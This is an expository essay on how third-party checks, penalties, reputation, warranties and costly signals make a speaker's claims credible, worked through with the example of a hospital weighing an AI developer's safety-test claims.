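# External verification of a speaker's claims as a source of trust, and its use in AI governance

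## Why a speaker's word alone may not be believed

In external verification, a third party checks a speaker's claim against the facts for a listener who must decide whether to act on it. A bank lends to a firm because an outside accountant has checked the firm's books. A jury listens to a witness whom the other side's lawyer will cross-examine. In both cases, the listener may have reason to believe a stranger because the stranger expects the claim to be checked. Economists and political scientists have studied this since the early 1980s, first with formal models and then with experiments. It now matters for AI governance because much of what outsiders know about the most capable models comes from the companies that build and sell them.

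Suppose an AI developer offers a hospital a new model that sorts emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor, and says that the model passed a safety test. The hospital has to decide whether to buy it, but did not watch the test and has no staff who could repeat it.

Suppose that a model that passes the test is safe, and that before the developer says anything, the hospital thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely. Buying a safe model is worth 1 to the hospital, buying an unsafe one is worth −3, and not buying is worth 0. A purchase is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the hospital declines. It needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the model is safe before it buys. The developer's statement is therefore useful to the hospital only if it can raise that confidence from 50 per cent to at least 75.

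### Cheap talk

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model can't yet rely on the developer's word that the model passed its test. The developer pays nothing to make the statement, nobody can check it, and nothing happens to the developer if it is false. Economists call this cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The developer wants the sale just as much whether or not the model passed, so it says "passed" either way. A hospital that understands this learns nothing from the statement, so its confidence that the model passed stays at 50 per cent and it doesn't buy.

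Cheap talk can be credible when the speaker has no incentive to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticizes economists for swinging between two assumptions, that talk is never credible and that it generally leads people to efficient outcomes, and rejects both. It gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she tells the employer the truth about her ability, and the employer believes her because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so much more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way. Sally is equally willing to lie in both cases, so the difference in her credibility comes from her incentives.

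The hospital is in the same position as the second employer, with the same stakes of 1 and 3. This also hurts honest developers. A developer whose model passed loses a sale that would have benefited both sides, because a developer whose model failed could make all the same claims.

Most dealings fall somewhere between full agreement and full conflict. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a graduate course at MIT, the wish to understand these intermediate cases prompted the paper that founded the theory. In that paper, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then settles how well both of them do. They showed that the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found incorrect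 statements in the proof and repaired them; the theorem itself stands.)

A variant of the hospital case shows why a range can be credible when an exact figure is not. Suppose the hospital is choosing how widely to use the model, from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (in every department). The right extent depends on test results that only the developer has seen, and every value is equally likely. The developer wants the hospital to go 0.1 further than is right for its patients, but no further, since a failure on a ward would hurt the developer too. The hospital cannot rely on an exact figure, because it would subtract 0.1 to correct for the developer's bias, the developer would anticipate this and add 0.2, and so on. But the developer can credibly say "low" if the right value is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The hospital then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65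 for "high". If the right value is exactly 0.3, the developer wants the hospital to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two reports. It prefers to say "low" when the value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

In Wolitzky's version, the general rule for the boundaries is xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + 4b, where b is the amount by which the speaker would like the listener to overshoot. With b = 0.1, the boundaries 0, 0.3 and 1 satisfy it. A smaller b allows more and finer ranges. Once b reaches 0.25, the speaker cannot credibly distinguish even "low" from "high", and the listener learns nothing. So talk can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer. The yes-or-no purchase, where the developer wants a yes regardless, is about the worst case.

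Even a seller who only wants to sell can sometimes say something believable. Wolitzky gives an example from later work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and does not mind which one the buyer takes. The seller can then truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer with two models could likewise tell the hospital which did better in the test. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods would presumably let that preference decide what it says. A developer that earns a little more on one model would recommend that one.

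Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. They describe listeners as starting from the literal meaning of a statement and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" When a company with a product to sell makes a safety claim, the commercial motive is easy to see.

### What the listener has to believe

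Voters know little about many of the measures on the ballot and take advice from broadcasters, newspapers and campaign groups they will never meet. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that voters should listen only if they believe that the speaker knows the relevant facts and has reason to be truthful.

Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of lecture slides, describes a game in which a listener chooses between two options and a speaker, who may lie, says "better" or "worse" about one of them. The listener is unsure which option is better, whether the speaker knows (probability k) and whether the speaker shares her interests (probability c). With nothing else added to the game, the speaker's word can guide her choice only if k is above zero and c is above one half. These are minimum requirements, and more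 is needed when the stakes are high.

Suppose the developer knows the test result. With probability c it wants what the hospital wants and tells the truth; otherwise it wants only the sale and always says "passed". On hearing "passed", the hospital's confidence that the model is safe becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)), which reaches 75 per cent only when c is at least two thirds. Lupia and McCubbins's opposed speaker wants the listener to choose wrongly every time, so with the same stakes c must be at least three quarters. Few hospitals could be that confident that a company they have just met shares their interests.

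The hospital needs a ground for belief other than shared interests, and Lupia and McCubbins's main addition was to show what else can serve. A listener who doubts that the speaker shares her interests may still believe him if he faces a sufficient threat of verification or a sufficient penalty for lying, or if he must spend enough money or effort to speak. In *Hearing Voices*, a review of the book in the *Yale Law Journal*, Joseph (1999) points to the courtroom as an illustration. Jurors often believe witnesses they know nothing about, because lawyers test the testimony by cross-examination and a witness who lies under oath may be prosecuted for perjury. How much is sufficient depends on what the speaker stands to gain from a believed lie, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure will not restrain a developer who hopes to win a large contract.

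Trust therefore depends partly on the speaker's situation. Lupia lists "personal character is the key" among the common assumptions his account opposes, and Joseph contrasts the book with the tradition, going back to Aristotle, in which persuasion depends on the listener's assessment of the speaker. The hospital can ask who would find out if the claim were false, and what the developer would lose if they did. Those questions are often easier to answer than whether the developer's managers are honest.

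A scrupulous developer will tell the truth even when no one checks, but the hospital cannot tell which developers are scrupulous. Listeners may also not give equal weight to a speaker's own motives and to outside penalties as reasons for trust. In *Knowing When to Trust Others*, Boudreau and colleagues (2009) recorded brain responses which they took to mean that people find a speaker who shares their interests slightly more informative than one kept honest by a penalty, even when they act on what both speakers say.

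The requirement that the speaker know the facts may be the harder one to meet in the hospital's case. The developer knows whether its model passed the test, but it may have no idea whether the model is safe in this emergency department, with these patients and these nurses. A penalty for lying does little about an honest mistake. Checking can do more. In Lupia and McCubbins's game, verification means that with some probability the listener receives the true answer in place of whatever the speaker said, which helps her whether the speaker was lying or merely wrong. But it helps only with the question that the checker examined, so confirming the test score does not confirm that the model suits the hospital.

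Joseph makes a related complaint, that the theory deals only with choices between two options. She cites a lawsuit over contaminated wells in which jurors had to say whether particular chemicals had reached the water, and when. The jurors said they could not determine many of the dates. A hospital's decision to buy is a yes or a no, but the claim behind it has several parts (which patients, which errors, compared with what), and a listener can have good reason to believe one part but not another.

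### Ways of backing a claim

External verification, or checking for short, requires a third party. If a university laboratory reruns the developer's test and publishes the result, that is external verification. If the hospital hires engineers and runs the test itself, it no longer depends on the developer's word, but many listeners cannot afford to do this. A third-party audit is a more formal kind of checking, in which an outside body systematically examines an organisation's claims and practices and states a conclusion. The laboratory looks at one score, while an auditor might also look at how the developer chose the test, how many times it ran it and who signed off the result.

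A penalty for lying is whatever the speaker loses when somebody exposes a false claim. It may be a fine, a payment due under the contract, or business from other hospitals that hear about the lie.

A costly signal is an observable action that costs a speaker more if their claim is false than if it is true. The developer might offer the first year free and charge the hospital only if it then keeps the model. A developer that knows its model failed expects the hospital to return it after a year of unpaid work, so it has less reason to make the offer. Lupia and McCubbins's cost of speaking is looser, because their speaker bears it for any statement, true or false. Bearing that cost shows that the speaker cares about the outcome. This doesn't help the hospital much, because a developer with a failed model also cares about the sale.

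Disclosure means that the speaker shows the evidence. In theorists' strict sense, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, as when the developer hands over a test log it cannot alter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into studies of disclosure in this sense and studies of cheap talk. Listeners seem to rely more on a claim when the speaker cannot lie. In an experiment reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, people could tell a prospective partner how generous they had been in an earlier game. When they could lie about it, 19 per cent of the partners trusted only those who claimed to have been generous. When they could not lie, 34 or 40 per cent did, depending on the version.

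### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the listener, here the hospital's readiness to act on what the developer says. Trustworthiness is a property of the speaker, here how reliably the developer's statements turn out to be true. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) point out in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* that people generally have to decide whether to trust with incomplete information about the other side's trustworthiness. Either can therefore exist without the other. *The Democratic Dilemma* makes the same distinction. By Joseph's account of the book, a speaker's actual knowledge and interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for persuasion, because the listener responds to what she perceives. She learns something if her perceptions are right, but a speaker can deceive her if they are wrong.

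Checking makes the developer's statements more reliable if the developer expects a check, and it gives the hospital a reason to believe them if the hospital knows that the developer expects one. Suppose the hospital wrongly believes that a regulator reruns every developer's safety tests, and the developer knows that no regulator does. The hospital then trusts the developer more, although the developer has no more reason to tell the truth, and the hospital is worse off than if it had never heard of the regulator. In the opposite case, a laboratory does rerun the tests and the developer reports honestly because it expects the check, but nobody has told the hospital. The hospital, still 50 per cent confident, turns down a safe model.

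## How the chance of being checked changes what is said and believed

A university laboratory might rerun some developers' safety tests and publicly report any false claims it finds. If it reports them before the hospital buys a model, the hospital can learn of a failed test in time to refuse the model. Early reporting may also deter developers from making false claims, since a developer that expects exposure has less to gain from lying.

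Suppose that 100 developers all say "passed" at first, although only 60 of their models passed and 40 failed. If the laboratory exposes half of the false claims and the developers don't change what they say, it corrects 20 claims and leaves 20 uncorrected. If the prospect of exposure instead leads all 40 to admit the failure, the laboratory has nothing to correct, but the hospital can believe every "passed" it hears. The number of lies a checker exposes is therefore a poor guide to its value, because a count of zero may mean either that everyone is honest or that nobody is checking.

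The laboratory can correct a developer's false claims even if the developer has never heard of it, but it can deter false claims only if the developer expects a check and has a reason to mind being checked. In Lupia's version of the game, both correction and deterrence can happen, because the true answer sometimes replaces the speaker's and the speaker knows this when deciding what to say.

Correction can also occur without deterrence. Yang (2024), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, gives the example of an online platform that earns a commission on every sale. Product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price is 0.6. The platform recommends everything above 0.2, because the average quality of those products is 0.6, just enough to make a customer buy. Suppose some customers learn the true quality for free. The platform keeps the same rule,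 since it cannot sway the customers who know the truth and the others are in the same position as before. The information saves some people from a bad purchase but does not improve the recommendations. If customers can instead choose to look up the quality, at a cost of 0.01 and with a 90 per cent chance of success, the platform raises its standard to 0.34, because it now has to consider whether a recommendation will lead customers to check. An experiment in *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* also found correction without deterrence, as senders whose messages went through fact-checking chose no higher accuracy than senders whose messages did not.

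### When a lie pays

Let v be the chance of being checked, meaning the probability that someone examines a false claim, finds that it is false and reports this. All three steps must succeed, so v may be well below the share of claims that a checker examines. Let G be the developer's gain from a believed lie, compared with telling the truth, and let F be its penalty if the lie is exposed. Assume that the developer cares only about its average return and that the hospital believes any uncorrected claim.

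A developer whose model failed can admit it and make no sale, which counts as zero. If it lies and the check comes before the hospital acts, it gains G with probability 1 − v and loses F with probability v. The lie pays when (1 − v)G is greater than vF. Rearranging, the developer has no reason to lie if

v ≥ G / (G + F).

If the check comes after the hospital has bought the model, the developer gets G either way and exposure costs it only F. The lie then pays when G is greater than vF, and honesty requires

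v ≥ G / F.

If F is smaller than G, a later check cannot keep the developer honest, even if exposure is certain. The table gives the lowest chance of being checked that makes honesty worthwhile when G is 10.

| Penalty F | Check before the hospital acts | Check after the hospital acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

With no penalty, honesty is as good as lying only if exposure is certain, because the developer has nothing to lose by lying. The timing of the audit matters a lot when the penalty is modest. At F = 10, an audit before release has to catch half of all false claims, while an audit after release has to catch all of them. At F = 90, the two thresholds are nearly the same, because the penalty outweighs the sale whenever it is imposed.

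A developer goes on selling a model after release, so an audit some months later can still take away part of the gain. Let r be the share of G that the developer has already earned, and will keep, when the audit report appears. The condition becomes v ≥ G / ((1 − r)G + F). If the hospital signs a five-year contract that it can cancel after a bad audit, and the audit comes after one year, r is 0.2. With G and F both 10, the required chance is 10/18, or about 0.56. This is much closer to the 0.5 required for an audit before release than to the 1 required if the developer keeps the whole gain. A cancellation clause can therefore provide most of the deterrence of an earlier audit, though it doesn't help the patients treated in the first year. Auditors who work after release can also use evidence of how the model performed in real wards, and may catch false claims that they would have missed earlier.

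The formulas also suggest that large penalties can keep speakers honest even when checks are rare. If the penalty F is 990, a pre-release check that catches one lie in a hundred is enough, and a larger penalty would allow even rarer checks. Border and Sobel (1987) mention this argument in *Samurai Accountant*, a study of how a tax collector, a manager or a band of brigands might extract money from people who know more about their own wealth, but they deliberately rule it out. In their model nobody can pay more than they have, and they point out that courts limit what managers and governments may do to people. A small developer likewise cannot pay more than it has. If its entire assets are worth 5 and a believed lie would bring in 10, a pre-release check must catch at least two thirds of lies to deter lying, and no later audit can deter it.

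Less drastic measures may be enough when the parties' interests partly agree. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that a speaker whose interests partly agree with the listener's can be fully honest even when the listener detects lies less than half the time. Under the pre-release condition, the detection threshold is below one half whenever the speaker would lose more from exposure than it would gain from a believed lie. This is easier to satisfy when the speaker has little to gain from misleading the listener.

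### What an uncorrected claim is worth

The hospital has to decide what to believe when a developer says "passed" and no correction has appeared. Suppose first that checking deters nobody, so every developer with a failed model lies. Let p be the prior chance that the model is safe. Safe models always produce an uncorrected claim. Unsafe ones, which make up the remaining 1 − p, do so only when the lie escapes exposure, with probability 1 − v. By Bayes' rule, the hospital's confidence on hearing an uncorrected "passed" is

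p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v)).

With p = 0.6, this is 0.60 when v is 0, 0.75 when v is 0.5, and about 0.94 when v is 0.9. In the example of the 100 developers, v = 0.5 leaves 60 true claims and 20 lies, so 75 per cent of the remaining claims are true. A listener can therefore have good reason to believe speakers who are all willing to lie to her, as long as the checker removes enough of the lies first.

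Checking leaves the hospital's average level of trust unchanged. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, sets out the general rule that a rational listener's belief, averaged over everything she might hear, must equal her initial belief. The hospital reaches 75 per cent confidence in 80 cases and zero in the 20 that the laboratory corrects, so its average is still 60 per cent. Checking helps the hospital because it distinguishes between developers, which lets the hospital buy from some and refuse others.

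The formula assumes that the hospital sees only corrections. Suppose the laboratory also publishes confirmations, and checks true and false claims equally often. When v is 0.5, it confirms 30 of the 60 true claims and corrects 20 of the 40 lies, which leaves 30 true claims and 20 false ones unexamined. The hospital is certain of the confirmed claims, but its confidence in the unexamined ones drops back to 60 per cent. The figure of 75 per cent was an average over the two groups. A developer with a safe model would welcome a published confirmation, but if the laboratory didn't check its claim, the developer would be worse off than if the laboratory published only corrections.

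The same chance of being checked raises belief much more when it deters lies than when it only corrects them. At v = 0.5 and with no penalty, an uncorrected claim deserves 75 per cent confidence. If a penalty of 10 matches a gain of 10, that chance is just enough to keep every developer honest, and the claim deserves full confidence. A check made after purchase can only work by deterrence, because it removes no lies before the hospital decides. The formula for the hospital's confidence then no longer includes v, and if every developer with a failed model lies, that confidence stays at p.

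### When some speakers lie and some listeners doubt

Suppose the hospital would lose 4 from an unsafe model and still gain 1 from a safe one. It now needs to be 80 per cent confident that the model is safe before it buys. With p = 0.6, correction alone gives it that confidence only if v is at least 0.625. Now suppose v is 0.4, checks happen before the purchase, and G and F are both 10. This value of v is too low for correction alone to be enough, and it is also below the honesty threshold of 0.5.

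Neither universal lying nor universal honesty is stable among developers with failed models. If they all lied, the hospital's confidence in an uncorrected claim would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or about 71 per cent, which is too low for it ever to buy. A lie would then bring no sale and a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, so developers would stop lying. If they all stopped, the hospital would believe every claim, and lying would become profitable again.

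The stable outcome lies in between, with enough lying to leave the hospital unsure whether to buy, and enough doubt to leave the developers unsure whether to lie. Let q be the share of developers with failed models that lie. The hospital is indifferent when

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × q) = 0.8,

which gives q = 0.625. Let b be the probability that the hospital believes an uncorrected claim. A developer with a failed model is indifferent when the average gain equals the average loss, so 0.6 × b × 10 = 0.4 × 10, and b = 2/3. Nobody needs to toss a coin for this to happen. Among many developers and many hospitals, it is enough that 62.5 per cent of the developers with failed models lie and that two thirds of the hospitals believe what they hear.

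Of the 40 developers with failed models, 25 lie. The laboratory exposes 10 of them, leaving 15 false claims and 60 true ones. The true claims are then 80 per cent of the total, which is exactly the share at which a hospital that buys gains nothing on average. Developers with safe models gain, because they now make the sale two times in three, whereas without any check they would have sold nothing.

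A small improvement in checking leads to more lying. At v = 0.2, about 47 per cent of developers with failed models lie, and the hospital believes an uncorrected claim a quarter of the time. At v = 0.49, about 74 per cent lie, and the hospital nearly always believes an uncorrected claim. Better checking removes more lies before they reach the hospital, so more developers can lie before its confidence in an uncorrected claim falls below 80 per cent. At v = 0.5, the expected penalty for lying equals the expected gain, and lying stops. The hospital's average return then rises from zero to 0.6, because it buys all the safe models and none of the others.

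Ederer and Min found a similar pattern in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (2022), where the speaker decides in advance how often to lie and the listener has some chance of detecting a lie. The speaker lies more as detection improves. When the chance of detection is low, the extra lying cancels the whole benefit to the listener. Above a certain level, further improvement helps the listener and hurts the speaker. A modest programme of checks may therefore keep exposing lies without helping the people it was meant to protect.

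### Paying for fewer checks

Economists first studied verification largely as a problem of cost. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who finances a firm but cannot see how much it has earned. An audit would reveal the earnings without error but use up resources. If a given report must either always or never lead to an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. A firm that does well pays a fixed sum and is not audited, while a firm that does badly declares that it cannot pay that sum, is audited and pays less.

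Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose that the firm earns either 100, of which it owes the investor 60, or 40, of which it owes 30. An honest firm that earned 100 keeps 40. If it claims to have earned only 40, it keeps 70 if there is no audit, but the investor takes everything if an audit exposes the lie. A firm that cares only about its average return will be honest if the 40 it keeps by telling the truth is at least its average return from lying, which is 70 multiplied by the chance of escaping an audit. The investor therefore needs to audit only 3/7 of the claims of low earnings. In the terms used above, G is 30, F is 40, and G / (G + F) is 3/7. This saves more than half the cost of auditing every such claim, and the firm is just as honest.

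Townsend considered this a serious criticism of his main results, which assume that audits are not random. He noted that in practice government agencies examine banks at somewhat unpredictable times, companies do the same with their own divisions, and tax authorities are said to choose some returns at random.

Checks should also go to the claims that a speaker could gain by making falsely. Border and Sobel found that an efficient tax collector audits low reports of wealth more often than high ones, and never audits the highest, because nobody gains by pretending to be richer than they are. In their example with three levels of wealth, the scheme that raises the most money after costs audits the lowest report with probability 3/5 and the middle one with probability 1/5. The hospital's laboratory can use a simpler rule, skipping developers that admit their model failed and spending the whole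 budget on checking those that say "passed".

A laboratory's checks may be limited by staff rather than money. If 20 developers say "passed" and the laboratory can rerun only five tests, v is at most 0.25, and with G = 10 the penalty has to be at least 30 to keep them honest. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a related problem, in which an authority divides a resource among people who all want as much as possible, and it can audit only some of them. Their best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to what people receive. These changes partly make up for the limited auditing by making overclaiming less attractive.

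Random checks save money only if speakers are penalized when caught lying. In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, Levkun (2022) models a fact-checker that has its own goals and whose costly checks sometimes fail to settle whether a claim is true. It can check any share of claims, but it does best to check all of them if the cost is below a certain level and none otherwise. The hospital example shows how such an all-or-nothing result can arise. With no penalty, every developer with a failed model lies, and the hospital refuses to buy until v reaches 0.625. Beyond that point, each further check adds the same value, so if one is worth paying for, all of them are. With a penalty of 10, checking half of the claims achieves as much as checking all of them.

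### Why a checker may stop checking

All of this assumes that the checker will do what it said it would do. But if the threat of checking makes every developer honest, the checker spends its money confirming claims it already knows to be true. It would prefer to keep the threat and skip the checks, and once developers suspect this, the threat becomes less effective. Border and Sobel noted this problem in their own model. The tax collector who induces honest reports "knows what an audit will reveal", and since efficient schemes give a rebate to taxpayers whose reports prove true, he would have to pay for both the audit and the rebate.

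Suppose the hospital's laboratory decides about each claim afresh, a check costs it 1, and exposing a lie is worth 20 to it. It will check only if at least one in 20 claims of "passed" is false. With 60 true claims, that means about three false ones, so about three of the 40 developers with failed models must keep lying for checks to remain worthwhile. With G and F both 10, the laboratory checks half of the claims, because at that rate developers with failed models do equally well by lying or telling the truth. If the laboratory could commit in advance to checking slightly more than half, none of them would lie.

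A heavier penalty does not remove these last few lies. If F rises from 10 to 90, the laboratory needs to check only a tenth of the claims, and it cuts back to that level. But checking is still worthwhile to it only if at least one claim in 20 is false, so about three developers still lie. Cheaper checks would reduce the lying, as would a laboratory that cared more about finding false claims. If exposing a false claim were worth 200 to the laboratory, it would keep checking even if only one claim in 200 were false.

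The problem is worse when the listener has to do her own checking and the speaker designs the evidence. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, analyses a speaker who chooses how demanding a test to run and a listener who sees the result for free but must spend effort to find out how good the test was. For example, the developer might run one safety test, and the hospital could pay an engineer to study its design. If the developer expects the hospital to do so, it will choose a test just demanding enough to persuade the hospital to buy. The engineer's report then leaves the hospital no better off on average, so the hospital will not pay for one. Without that check, the developer may as well run a test that any model would pass, and the hospital, expecting this, ignores the result. Communication breaks down even if studying the test costs very little. It becomes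 possible again if outside rules require the developer to choose among demanding tests, just as rules of procedure limit what a prosecutor may put to a jury.

Secrecy can also give a developer a reason to run a real test. If the developer can run several tests in secret and show only one, a hospital that finds a suspiciously easy test can infer that the developer is hiding a failure on a harder one, and refuse to buy. In the developer's best outcome, it starts with an informative test and reports the result if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer sometimes gives up and sometimes runs an empty test that the model is sure to pass. The hospital checks some of the time. As in the laboratory's case, a little cheating persists because the hospital would otherwise have no reason to check.

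One remedy is to let someone with different incentives decide whether to audit. Border and Sobel suggest, half seriously, that brigands who wanted villagers to trust their audit policy might swear by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy whose officials had reason to carry out audits the brigands would rather skip. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, makes the second idea precise for income tax. A government that cannot commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can if it delegates the policy to a manager whose pay depends on aggregate figures the public can see. It does worse if it keeps the decision and commits only to those figures. Di Porto applied the theory to Italian tax audits, estimating how much enforcement loses when auditors are not bound by a policy set in advance.

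For the laboratory, the equivalent would be a contract that pays it to rerun a fixed share of the tests, chosen at random, whatever the results. Its staff would then keep checking even in years when every claim turned out to be true.

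## Checking compared with penalties, costly signals and shared interests

A laboratory contracted to rerun a fixed share of a developer's safety tests still needs staff, money and access to the models. A hospital without such a laboratory might instead consider what the developer would lose by lying, what the developer has spent to back its claim, or whether the two want the same thing. Most of these alternatives don't fully replace checking, because they work only if somebody eventually finds out the truth.

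### Penalties

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which began the modern economic study of law enforcement, assumes that offenders weigh their gain against the risk of punishment. An offender who cares only about averages is deterred by the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A fine of 20 imposed on half of all liars has an expected value of 10, as does a fine of 1,000 imposed on one liar in a hundred. Catching half of all liars takes many inspectors, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, so in theory a government should fine heavily and inspect rarely. The honesty threshold G/(G + F) implies the same trade-off, since a larger F allows a smaller v.

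The trade breaks down when the developer cannot pay, since raising a fine above its total assets adds no deterrence.

Heavier penalties may also make courts less willing to convict. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that this happens when judges and juries fear punishing the innocent. Suppose investigators expose one lie in ten. If courts impose a fine of 100 in nine out of ten cases that reach them, the expected penalty for a lie is 9. If they impose a fine of 1,000 in only one case in 20, the expected penalty is 5, so the tenfold increase has weakened the deterrent. To spare defendants, juries in eighteenth-century England sometimes valued stolen goods just below the sum that carried the death penalty.

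A large fine also does not deter a developer that feels sure nobody will find the failed test, because the developer expects to pay nothing. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of discovery, which may be well below the true chance.

Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only for offenders who enjoy risk. Someone who dislikes risk should fear one chance in a hundred of losing 1,000 more than an even chance of losing 20, although the expected loss is the same. Most of the evidence nevertheless supports the common view. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found far more consistent support for the effect of certainty than for that of severity, and nearly all of the support for certainty concerned the chance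 of getting caught. One plausible reason is that a punishment several years away has little effect on someone deciding today.

Severity does have some effect. Helland and Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) estimates that California's very long sentences for a third serious offence cut felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among people who already had two. Friesen's laboratory study, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), found that an increase in severity deterred more than an equivalent increase in certainty, the reverse of the usual pattern. But participants in a laboratory know the odds and pay any fine at once. Most of the field evidence concerns street crime, and a company with a legal department may consider the size of a penalty more carefully than a burglar does. It still seems unwise to rely on very large fines with little checking for lies.

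### Reputation

A developer that nobody can fine may still lose customers if it lies. Suppose it expects to win four more hospital contracts, each worth a profit of 3, and would lose them all if this hospital found out that it had lied. Losing its reputation would be a penalty of 12. Discovery comes after the sale, so the developer keeps its gain of 10 from lying even if it is caught. The chance of being caught must therefore be at least 10/12, or 83 per cent, to keep it honest. With 20 future contracts, the penalty is 60 and a chance of one in six is enough. If the owners plan to sell the company next month, concern for its reputation may not restrain them at all.

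This reassures the hospital only if it believes that other hospitals would hear of the lie, would care, and could buy from someone else. It must also believe that people can tell a lie from a misunderstanding, which can take a long time. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, said that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for the board's concerns, and that they took years to conclude that they could not believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If her account is right, even directors, who can ask questions that customers cannot, were slow to reach a judgement.

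Concern for reputation can also make speakers less honest. In one of Little's models, an expert who has learned nothing prefers to guess, because admitting ignorance would reveal that he is no expert. A developer that never tested its model on children might likewise give the hospital a confident answer about children, particularly if the hospital is unlikely to learn that the answer was a guess.

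### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows why employers might pay more for a degree even if study taught students nothing useful. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. The more productive workers find schooling easier, so y units of it cost them only y/2, while the same amount costs the less productive workers y. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 with the schooling and 1 without it, so he doesn't get it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 with the schooling, so he does. The employers' belief that workers with more schooling are more productive is therefore correct, even though the schooling has made nobody more productive.

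The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose that a developer can publish a detailed, consistent record of every test it ran. Preparing the record costs 4 if the model passed. If the model failed, the developer has to invent a convincing record, which costs 12. When the sale is worth 10, a truthful developer publishes and keeps 6, while a liar would lose 2 by publishing and so stays silent. To rely on the record, the hospital needs to know roughly what it costs each developer and what the sale is worth, but nothing about either developer's character. If the contract covers every hospital in the country and is worth 30, the liar publishes too and makes 18, so a larger sale can make the same record useless as evidence.

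Little points out that the signal may go unused, because his version of the game always has another stable outcome in which nobody sends it and the listener ignores it. Signals can also leave truthful speakers worse off. If 30 per cent of Spence's workers belong to the less productive group and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average product of 1.7. That is more than the 1.4 the more productive workers keep after paying for school, but once employers look for schooling, a worker without it gets only 1.

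### Costs already paid and costs that depend on the truth

The record costs a truthful developer 4 and a liar 12, whatever happens later. Under a warranty, the developer pays only if its claim is later judged false. Suppose it promises the hospital 20 if the model is found to be unsafe within a year. A safe model has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a mistaken payout, so the promise costs a truthful developer 1 on average. If the hospital has a 60 per cent chance of recognising an unsafe model, the promise costs a liar 12 on average. The truthful developer keeps an average of 9 of the 10 it earns from the sale, compared with 6 when it has to prepare the record.

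But if the hospital recognises an unsafe model only 30 per cent of the time, the warranty costs the liar 6, and lying pays again. Buyers can tell without a third party that a refrigerator has stopped cooling, but a hospital may never notice that a model puts one patient in a thousand in the wrong queue. If it does notice, the developer can blame a nurse or a faulty sensor. A warranty on that kind of claim therefore needs someone to investigate failures.

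A warranty is also only as good as the developer's ability to pay. With a bond, the developer deposits the 20 with a bank in advance and gets it back if no failure is found. The two sides then need an arbiter to decide whether a failure has occurred. Insurance adds a third party that risks its own money. An insurer that expects to pay 12 on an unsafe model and 1 on a safe one has good reason to examine the model before quoting a price, so a low premium is evidence that the model is safe. But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the hospital learns nothing from it about the model's safety, and the developer has less incentive to be careful because the insurer covers the loss.

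The difference between the two kinds of cost matters most when a dishonest speaker has more to gain than an honest one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending money in advance would not convince rivals, because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one if they relax. It would therefore spend the same amount, wait, and break its word once it was strong enough. The hospital faces a small version of this problem if a careful developer earns 10 from a sale and a careless one earns 15 because it spends nothing on monitoring. If an expense is the same for both, the careless developer will bear it whenever the careful one would.

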